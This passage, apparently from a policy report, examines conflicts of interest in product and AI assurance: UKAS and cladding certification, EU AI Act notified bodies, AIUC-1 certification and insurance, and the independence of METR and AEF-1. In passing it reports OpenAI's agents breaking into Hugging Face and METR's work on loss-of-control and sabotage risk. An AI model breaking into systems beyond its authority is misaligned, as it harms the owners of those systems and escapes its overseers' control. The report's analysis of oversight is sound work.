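The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would assess products and issue certificates itself. Then manufacturers could no longer win leniency by offering a certifier more business. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it this task, a position it repeats in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). It argues that certifying products "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that one body would both test products and judge whether the testing was good enough.

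This concern is reasonable, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would be tempted to defend its decision. The government's silence about the 2001 test shows that public bodies can withhold bad results too. But the refusal leaves manufacturers choosing and paying their certifiers, which the inquiry saw as the root of the BBA's problems.

The government wants to supervise private assessors more closely instead. The housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, February 2026) proposes that every assessor of construction products should need a license from the national regulator and have a legal duty to act in the public interest. The regulator would also oversee UKAS. The ministry also plans new public laboratories for research and enforcement. These could retest products that private certifiers had approved, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat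 re-measured pollution, and the regulator would not have to issue certificates itself.

Progress has been slow. In September 2026 the UK government listed the recommendation on certification as still in progress and was considering replies to the white paper. It has since published its response, but creating the single regulator will take an act of Parliament.

### How accreditors check each other

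Accreditors like UKAS undergo peer evaluation under ISO/IEC 17011. Typically, a regional association such as European Accreditation assembles a team from several of its members. The team reads the accreditor's procedures, visits its offices and goes with its assessors to laboratories and certifiers. It reports what needs correcting, and a committee of members decides whether the accreditor may join or remain in the association's recognition agreement. The process repeats every few years. Peers also evaluate the regional associations, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the association for the Americas.

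Accreditors that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A Spanish importer can then rely on a test by an accredited Korean laboratory without paying to repeat it in Spain. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, saves exporters a lot of money, but it also lets one country's weak accreditor affect buyers elsewhere.

Two world bodies used to run these agreements: ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF for certifiers. According to ENAC, Spain's national accreditor, they decided to merge in October 2019 and legally established their successor five years later. The successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), or Global ACI, admitted 156 accreditors in 2025 and has run its own recognition arrangement since January 2026.

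Peer evaluators understand the work and share an interest in keeping the system credible. But UKAS belonged to these agreements throughout the years the inquiry criticized, so peer evaluation evidently didn't make it carry out its own checks. This isn't very surprising, because a visiting team sees only a small part of a national accreditor's work, and its members know that colleagues will soon be evaluating them. Expelling a national accreditor would also cast doubt on thousands of certificates, most of them probably sound, so the other members have good reason to ask for corrections instead.

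### One national accreditor or several

Under a 2008 EU regulation, a member state may appoint only one national accreditor. The accreditor must be a nonprofit and can't compete with the assessors it accredits or with other national accreditors. Assessors must normally use their own country's accreditor. Britain appointed UKAS under this regulation and kept a single national accreditor after leaving the EU.

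The United States lets private accreditors compete, so an American laboratory can compare their prices, speed and expertise. Two of these accreditors are ANAB and the International Accreditation Service. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains the merger to the organizations it accredits. The International Accreditation Service's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026) announces that the service has signed the new arrangement. Some federal agencies accept private accreditation, while others, such as OSHA, decide for themselves which laboratories qualify.

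The case for a single accreditor is that competition lets assessors shop for the most lenient one. The EU regulation's rationale is that accreditation is the last level of control and competition would make it too commercial. Supporters of competition reply that a monopoly can be slow, expensive and complacent, and that nobody can compare its work with a rival's. If one of several accreditors does badly, a regulator can stop accepting its accreditations, and the country's laboratories can still use another.

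The UKAS case shows that a monopoly accreditor can also be lenient, but it doesn't show that competition would have helped. If BRE had been able to change accreditors in 2021, UKAS might have backed down even sooner. For AI evaluators, the number of accreditors probably matters less than whether someone independent retests the evaluators' results. If several accreditors compete, they should all have to use the same proficiency tests, so that an evaluator gains little by switching to a more lenient accreditor.

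### Where the checking stops

No higher accreditor oversees Global ACI. Governments, courts and buyers have to decide whether to trust the system, and all three have trouble judging it.

Governments decide whether accreditation has any legal effect. The British government appointed UKAS and had an agreement with it throughout, but didn't notice that UKAS was skipping checks on cladding certificates. Courts can examine an assessor's records and award damages, as the French courts did over PIP's implants, but only after people have been hurt.

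Buyers can refuse a certificate but usually lack the information to know when they should. The inquiry said that voluntary accreditation leaves designers and building owners "having to trust the certificate". It recommended that certificates include all the test results behind them, and that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history. The government accepted this in principle.

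The testing history would be especially useful for AI. Celotex's designers and customers could not easily learn that an earlier wall had failed. An AI developer can likewise commission several evaluations, or adjust a model and repeat the same evaluation, then publish only the best result. An evaluator's report should therefore list the earlier attempts it knows about, including those by other evaluators, and the developer should have to confirm that the list is complete.

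### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI developers can already get an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run its work. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI and its effects on people, choose suitable controls, assign staff to them, check whether they work, and correct what doesn't. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

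A certificate means that a certifier found such a system in place, not that any particular model is safe, accurate or hard to misuse. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, and the certifier doesn't have to test this. A company could follow a careful procedure and still accept a risk that outsiders would find alarming. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system had a similar weakness, since good procedures for buying gel didn't show what was in the implants.

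The certificate is still useful, because a company that can't say who is responsible for a model, or what it does after an incident, is unlikely to manage serious risks well. A buyer should read the certificate's scope first, then ask for separate evidence about the model.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems. Those rules ban consultancy, require someone outside the audit team to make the final decision, and require yearly audits between full reviews every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard includes criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff because the market is new. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

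An accreditor can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria for examining a certifier (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025). ANAB and UKAS both accredit certifiers for this work. In January 2025, before the new standard came out, Anthropic announced a certificate from Schellman, a certifier that ANAB accredits. The certificate is backed by Schellman's audit, ANAB's review of Schellman and a peer evaluation of ANAB, but nobody involved has to test Claude, Anthropic's model. UKAS's record is a good reason to ask how often the accreditor watches an AI audit, and whether its assessors could judge a risk assessment by its quality rather than its length.

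### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does more to regulate individual systems. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices. Some of these systems need a notified body's approval.

The Act separates the roles fairly clearly. The Commission asks European standards organizations to write the technical standards. The notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design or market the systems it assesses, or do consultancy that would compromise its judgment. It must carry liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability.

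Under the EU AI Act, each member state appoints a notifying authority, which examines applicants and designates those that qualify as notified bodies. It can leave the examination to the national accreditor. The authority can't sell assessments or consultancy, and whoever examines an application can't also decide on it. The European Commission has asked member states how they will meet these rules. Countries have chosen different arrangements, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. In Cyprus, one commissioner designates notified bodies and also supervises AI products on the market. If a notified body there approved a dangerous system, the same commissioner who designated the body would have to act against the system.

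The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main deadlines:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as biometrics and hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product-safety notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

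There may be few or no notified bodies under the Act so far. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could start only after the EU and member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. Its members would benefit from an easier process, but the warning is plausible because less than two years would then remain to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

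The new law tries to avoid a bottleneck by letting existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they already cover, provided that their earlier designation included checks on independence and competence. They can submit one application for both kinds of designation where the product law allows it, and a body designated for several kinds of product needs to apply only once under the AI Act. This will save time, but UKAS's experience suggests some caution. UKAS learned little about the BBA's other 12 categories from its one review of cladding certificates, and skill in checking elevators is weak evidence of skill in checking a machine learning system. The law partly addresses this by listing types of AI technology, including generative AI, so that a body's designation can specify which types it is competent to assess.

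Notified bodies will have a limited role even after designation. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems can need a notified body's assessment. Developers of these systems can often do the assessment themselves if they fully apply the official standards. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't require a notified body's certificate.

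A developer normally chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP did. The new law makes an exception for certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the EU's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The developer still pays that body directly, so the two are less separate than in Gujarat, but the developer can't reward leniency with more work. The Commission can also take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The exception will probably cover few systems, mostly biometric ones, but the same arrangement would be good for frontier models too.

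## AIUC-1: an AI standard from a company that sells insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, combines more roles than UL Solutions does with UL 3115. It writes a standard for AI agents, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. AIUC's founders set out to sell insurance and certification together, whereas insurers set up UL to reduce their own losses.

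AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). It has now raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). Its customers are mostly companies that sell other businesses agents for jobs such as answering customers' calls or processing invoices.

### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC sent the full list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* contains 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

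Suppose an AI customer service agent tries to issue a refund it has no authority to give. Under AIUC-1, the developer should restrict the agent to approved tools, limit its transactions and log what it does. Requiring a person to approve sensitive actions is optional. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attacks, harmful answers, answers on topics outside the agent's job, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, and misuse of tools. AINews' *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment* reports that a certificate requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks. These tests provide much more direct evidence than a UL 3115 review of the customer's documents.

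The requirements are weakest on the most dangerous kinds of misuse. To address cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a developer must "implement or document" guardrails, so a written description may be enough. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask what testing supports the safety and society requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer has a lot of freedom to choose what to have certified.

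AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes a list of changes. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, those who helped develop it include the research organization MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance, a Stanford laboratory and more than 250 security executives. Many of the executives work for companies that buy agents, so they have good reason to want demanding requirements. But they advise a private company, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's status as a standard comes from AIUC's own authority.

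### Who does what, and who pays

A developer chooses and pays an auditor from AIUC's approved list. The auditor checks the developer's policies, code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests the agent. AIUC reviews both sets of results and decides whether to issue the certificate. The audit is annual, with new tests each quarter. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups, AIUC's business consists of the standard, recurring audits, and insurance priced using the audit's results.

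Almost everyone involved has a second role:

| Step | Who does it | Second role |
|---|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC | Sells tests, certificates and insurance based on it |
| Approve auditors | AIUC | Needs auditors to bring in and serve clients |
| Choose and pay the auditor | The developer | Is the company under audit |
| Audit the developer's controls | Firms such as Schellman, BSI and Sensiba | Help the client prepare |
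| Test the agent | AIUC | Wrote the requirement for outside tests, and helps clients fix problems |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | Judges its own tests |
| Sell insurance | AIUC, with established insurers | Decides who is eligible by issuing certificates |

AIUC counts as a third party, but when it requires quarterly outside tests and then runs them, it creates demand for its own service. The approved auditors would be the outsiders most likely to notice if its tests were too easy, but they depend on AIUC for permission to do these audits.

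AIUC calls its approval of auditors "accreditation", but it is closer to a company choosing its subcontractors than to a higher body checking the whole process. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full approval. Outside accreditors have examined some of these auditors, though for other work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises accreditation from three national bodies, including UKAS, next to its AIUC-1 audits. Those accreditations cover ISO/IEC 42001, not AIUC-1, and a hurried buyer could easily miss the difference.

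The help that clients receive is another problem. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team looks for gaps before certification and helps the client close them. Schellman says it provides "certification guidance" as well as collecting evidence. Helping to fix a client's agent and then certifying it would be hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 17065's ban on consultancy. AIUC could apply for accreditation under that standard, which allows a certifier to own its rules. To be accredited, it would probably have to stop giving this help, and an outside body would examine its testing for the first time.

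### The joint offering with the accountants

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2 examinations, in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over security and related matters such as privacy. Many businesses ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a software supplier with their data. In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

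The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The two complement each other fairly well. An accountant might check that only authorized employees can open a customer database, while AIUC tests whether a stranger can get the agent to reveal its contents. Companies usually renew a SOC 2 report once a year, and an agent can change many times in between, so the retests are useful.

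The accountants must also follow independence rules that AIUC didn't write. An accountant who examines a company's controls may not own shares in it, manage it, or charge a fee that depends on the result. Other accountants periodically review the accounting firm's work, and a state board can take away an accountant's license. The profession emphasizes this regulation in National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*. The regulation lets someone outside AIUC punish at least one participant for careless work.

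These rules don't change who picks and pays the accountant. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC examinations, despite the rules. The rules cover the accountant's ties to the client, but not AIUC's ties to the client or the accountant's dependence on AIUC for approval. Even if an accountant followed every rule and wrote an honest report on the database, AIUC alone would still decide whether its own tests showed a safe agent.

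In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, calls the offering promising but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results if assessors lack independence and expertise. She was mainly criticizing the White House accord, and her firm sells AIUC-1 audits, so she was not attacking a competitor.

AIUC can also revise its entire standard in the time AICPA spends collecting comments on proposed changes to its own. AICPA opened a public consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria in late October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Agents change quickly enough to justify AIUC's speed, but AIUC could still publish each draft a few weeks early and answer objections.

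### Why an insurer might certify carefully

AIUC's founders have a good answer to the criticism that the company has too many roles. An ordinary certifier collects its fee whether or not the product works, but if AIUC certifies and insures a bad agent, the agent's failures lead to claims and AIUC loses money. It therefore has a reason to test thoroughly and to turn away clients who don't deserve a certificate, even if they would pay well for one.

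This incentive also works faster than lawsuits like those over PIP's implants, because an insurer has to pay a valid claim, often within months, even if nobody was careless.

Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to write a better standard. A certifier has done its job if it perfectly applies a standard with a serious omission, like the one for the coffee pot's cord, but an insurer still has to pay for the fire. If AIUC sees several claims from a kind of failure that its tests don't cover, it can add a test in the next quarterly revision. This is probably the best argument for combining the roles.

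Insurers compete less to sell this kind of insurance than to sell ordinary business cover. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* describes insurers adding AI exclusions or limiting payouts for AI losses. A developer that can't get cover elsewhere has a strong reason to meet AIUC's requirements, even strict ones.

### When carelessness still pays

The argument depends on how much of the loss reaches the certifier. Take an invented company that charges $50,000 a year for certification and $30,000 for insurance, with claims capped at $1 million a year. Ignoring its costs, its expected profit from a client is:

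profit = F + r × (P − C)

F is the certification fee, P is the premium, C is the expected claims after the cap and any exclusions, and r is the share of the insurance business that the certifier keeps. For example, r is 1 if the certifier keeps all of the business, and 0.1 if other insurers take 90% of the premiums and pay 90% of the claims.

A sound agent causes one $20,000 loss a year on average, while a badly built one causes ten such losses. A third agent rarely fails, but each year it has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage, an amount Neely says a $20 coding agent could cause.

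| Agent | Expected damage a year | r | Expected claims (C) | Certifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Frequent failures | $200,000 | 1 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
| Rare disaster | $2,000,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Frequent failures, excluded from the policy | $200,000 | 1 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Frequent failures, mostly insured by others | $200,000 | 0.1 | $200,000 | $33,000 |

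The incentive works well in the second row, where failures are common and the policy pays for them. The certifier loses $120,000 by approving the bad agent, so it should refuse.

It fails badly for the rare disaster. The cap reduces an expected loss of $2 million to expected claims of $10,000, so the most dangerous agent is more profitable to certify than the sound one. Testing for rare disasters is also expensive and would save the certifier at most $10,000 a year in claims. AIUC-1's weak requirements on weapons and cyberattacks fit this pattern, though the difficulty of testing for such misuse may explain them just as well.

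Exclusions remove all of the incentive for the losses they apply to. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, can do the same. With a deductible of $25,000, the insurer would pay nothing for ten separate losses of $20,000. It might pay if they counted as one loss of $200,000, but then a single limit would apply to all of them. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, warn that it could be hard to decide how to count an AI tool's repeated errors.

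The last row is probably the most relevant to AIUC. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that traditional insurers back AIUC's first policy. If they pay most of the claims, AIUC could earn more from certification fees than it loses on a bad agent. In this example, approving the agent with frequent failures loses the certifier money only if it keeps at least 29% of the insurance business. AIUC hasn't disclosed how much it keeps.

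Outside insurers do reduce the risk that AIUC can't pay claims. Many agents run on the same few models, so a single flaw could lead to claims from hundreds of clients at once. Forty claims at the hypothetical $1 million limit would equal all the money AIUC has raised. Established insurers can pay more, and they have a reason to examine AIUC's tests before backing its policies. If they earn nothing from the certificates, they are a more independent check than AIUC's own financial stake.

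AIUC could also issue a certificate without taking on any risk. Certification makes a developer eligible for insurance but doesn't seem to oblige it to buy any. If AIUC doubted an agent, it could certify it but decline to insure it, and buyers might still trust the certificate.

A rule could require the certifier to keep a minimum share of the losses on every agent it certifies. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law made many companies that bundled loans into securities keep 5% of the credit risk. A 5% share wouldn't be enough in this example, so the minimum should depend on how much the certifier earns from fees. No realistic share would solve the problem of rare disasters, because the certifier couldn't pay for them.

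### What critics, insurers and customers say

The main criticism concerns conflicts of interest. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that they arise at every step, because AIUC writes the standard, tests, certifies and insures. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. The comparison is apt, since TBPN Digest says AIUC modeled its standard partly on Moody's. But AIUC may have to pay some of the losses on certified agents, whereas rating agencies didn't have to cover investors' losses on the bonds they rated.

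AIUC concedes part of the criticism. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assessments, and that relying on a few assessors or methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". It also said that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and that a bank must still check an agent in the setup it uses. AIUC asked for transparency about assessors' conflicts of interest, but its own statement of interest doesn't mention that it sells insurance.

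Customers are positive about AIUC-1 when announcing their own certificates. The voice AI company ElevenLabs, which bought the first policy, said the certificate and insurance would help its partners reduce risk, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI to audit firms, announced its certificate in May with praise from Schellman for its rigorous testing. The financial software company BlackLine followed in November, according to Bramwell's (2026) *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. These announcements show demand for the certificate, but a customer that passed isn't well placed to know whether the tests were too easy.

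AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Insurtech Insights that leading insurers are confident in its approach. Their willingness to back a policy is better evidence than his word, though they would risk little money if the policy had a low limit or broad exclusions. Chubb, a large insurer, sounds less sure in its leaflet for businesses, *Key questions to ask your insurance broker* (2026), which warns that AI incidents are already causing claims and disputes over what policies cover.

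A disputed insurance claim could force AIUC to choose between supporting the insurer and defending its certificate. Ropes & Gray notes that some insurers now make cover depend partly on how well the client governs its AI. If AIUC's policies did this, the insurer could save money by showing that a certified developer hadn't met the requirements, but that would suggest the certificate was wrong. A client could also reasonably worry about how the insurer might use evidence from the audit.

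No public figures show how many claims AIUC's policies have paid, or how many certificates AIUC has refused or withdrawn. The first policy is less than a year old, so a lack of claims wouldn't mean much yet. For now, AIUC could more easily report how many agents failed their first tests, how many never passed, and how many lost their certificates after a quarterly retest. Later, the insurers could compare claims on certified agents with claims on similar uncertified ones, which would be much better evidence than the number of simulated attacks.

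## METR and the AI Evaluator Forum: evaluators that help write the rules

AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest because it earns money from the certificates it issues. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, doesn't charge developers. Critics still argued in the autumn of 2026 that it isn't independent, because it recruits from the same small group of people as developers do, needs their permission for much of its work, and has helped write rules for the industry.

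### METR's overlapping jobs

METR tries to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In practice this involves several jobs:

- It helped shape developers' safety policies. METR prototyped an approach in which a developer plans stronger safeguards for when its models reach certain measured abilities, and METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on it.
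- It builds measurements. The best known rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Why donate?* gives the original finding, that this length doubled about every seven months, and METR has since reported faster growth.
- It evaluates models and reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR (2025) reports evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
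- It investigates incidents, including the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A developer might promise extra protections once its models can do a certain amount of AI research unaided. METR helped invent this kind of promise, measures the abilities involved, and reviews whether a developer has reached the threshold. This experience probably makes METR good at spotting vague thresholds. But METR has a reputation to protect, so it might be slow to conclude that such thresholds don't work, no matter who pays for its reviews.

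### What METR accepts instead of fees

METR relies mostly on donations. Its supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and funds that pool many donors' money. It also has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those with the most advanced models. This is much stricter than the practice of UL Solutions, TÜV Rheinland or the Joint Commission. However, the published rule doesn't mention former employees, some of whom may still own shares in the company they left.

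METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. When METR uses a developer's free tokens to test that developer's model, this is much like a manufacturer giving a laboratory a toaster to test. But METR says it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. Those are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could settle most of the concern by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each company.

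Access matters more to METR than tokens, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. In one way this makes METR more dependent on developers than an assessor that charges fees. A product-testing laboratory that loses a toaster manufacturer as a client can look for another, but only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's unreleased models. Pooled fees like those in Gujarat wouldn't solve this unless developers also had to admit whichever evaluator they were assigned.

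METR also agrees to keep developers' information confidential. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. Developers probably wouldn't give METR access without rules like these, but the rules mean that staff may know something worrying about a company and be unable to mention it when a journalist or a member of Congress asks.

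The best evidence that METR can resist these pressures is that it publicly criticizes the developers it depends on. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

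An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written either review. But the reviews can't show whether METR would have been harsher if it didn't need to be invited back, and in the November review METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question. A good test would be to give the same confidential evidence to a second group of experts who will never need Anthropic's permission for anything, and compare their conclusions with METR's.

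### Marriages, offices and job moves

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, a September Axios article by Curi (2026), reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies they examine. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety groups as too closely tied to the leading companies.

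A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. The timing is a decent answer to the charge that someone was investigating a spouse's organization. A thorough disclosure would also include the date OpenAI and Christiano began discussing the seat, because the prospect of a position can matter before it starts.

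The newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Much of its evidence on personal ties comes from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candor but says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

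This seems too sweeping. The accountant's example supports taking the affected person off the audit, and METR could do the same with an employee whose close friend works at Anthropic. But that doesn't mean every colleague of that employee has a conflict. The shared office is harder to dismiss, because it affects everyone who works there. People who eat lunch together may find it awkward to accuse each other of carelessness, even if they are all honest. METR could fix this fairly cheaply by moving.

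The evaluators are also closely connected with each other. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Dattani also co-founded AIUC, so although METR refuses AI companies' money, one of its board members helped start a business that sells certificates and insurance to companies that build AI agents. METR's measurements could help that business by making buyers more aware of what agents can do. The benefit is fairly indirect, and nobody has shown that it affected METR's work, but it belongs in a list of METR's interests.

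More broadly, Bak-Coleman charges that many of these organizations grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. Anthropic and OpenAI have employed many people who share those concerns. A shared outlook doesn't necessarily make an evaluator lenient. METR's donors mostly want to prevent catastrophes, so METR might just as easily exaggerate a risk as play it down.

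The more likely problem is that developers and evaluators worry about and neglect the same things. An evaluator that studies loss of control may have little to say about how a chatbot affects a depressed teenager. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which belongs to the same network of evaluators as METR, warns that badly designed third-party assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't help with this, so a developer would need to admit evaluators with different training and priorities.

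### Whether a small field excuses the ties

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR argues more specifically that METR needs staff who might otherwise work for a developer, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to compete with developers for those people.

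This is a good reason for METR to hire people from Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator staffed only by outsiders would be easier to mislead, much as UKAS's assessors struggled to judge fire tests from paperwork. But it doesn't justify letting a new employee assess a former employer immediately. Nor is it a reason to leave the connection out of a report, since disclosing it doesn't reduce the number of experts available.

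METR can often reassign staff to avoid conflicts of interest. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A researcher who had just left OpenAI could have worked on the other three, at least on the parts specific to one company. The researcher might still be biased for or against OpenAI's rivals, but that bias is weaker than a bias about OpenAI itself. Reassignment is harder if only one person at METR understands the technique under review. METR could then let that person explain the technique while colleagues write the conclusions.

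Job offers need a firmer rule because they create a conflict of interest during the assessment. A staff member who starts discussing a job with a developer should stop assessing that developer. The evaluator loses some staff time, but that does much less harm than a report readers can't trust.

### AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators and research organizations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist to use with each evaluation.

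*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the clauses on independence, under which the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

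The evaluators behind AEF-1 also use it. The Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as early adopters. No accreditor seems to check their answers to the checklist, so it is closer to a manufacturer's own declaration than to a certification. AEF-1 is voluntary, unlike the legal independence rules that California adopted in 2026.

The Forum doesn't appear to sell AEF-1 certificates, so it has no reason to make the standard complicated in order to sell help with it. Its members have a different temptation, which is to write conditions that they already meet. Bak-Coleman lists several cases that the checklist misses:

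- One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

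Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR evidently disclosed them even though the checklist didn't require it. METR deserves credit for this, but the omission is a weakness in the checklist. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could cover all three cases, but an evaluator in a hurry will probably answer only the specific questions.

Older fields have dealt with most of these problems. The journal *PNAS* treats an author's competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. The Forum could add a similar period to its checklist, along with a question about employment discussions. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work.

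AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rival. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could do the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OSHA worried about the same kind of ownership at Curtis-Straus, because an owner might want a competitor's product to fail. American heart specialists have a milder rule for panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

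No form can measure how much an evaluator hopes for future access, and this is the hardest gap to close. The evaluator could at least disclose how often it has worked with the developer before and whether the two are discussing more work.

### What AVERI proposes for audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of frontier developers. It doesn't appear to sell or conduct audits, so it has less reason than AIUC or UL Solutions to write requirements that suit its own services. Its executive director, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI.

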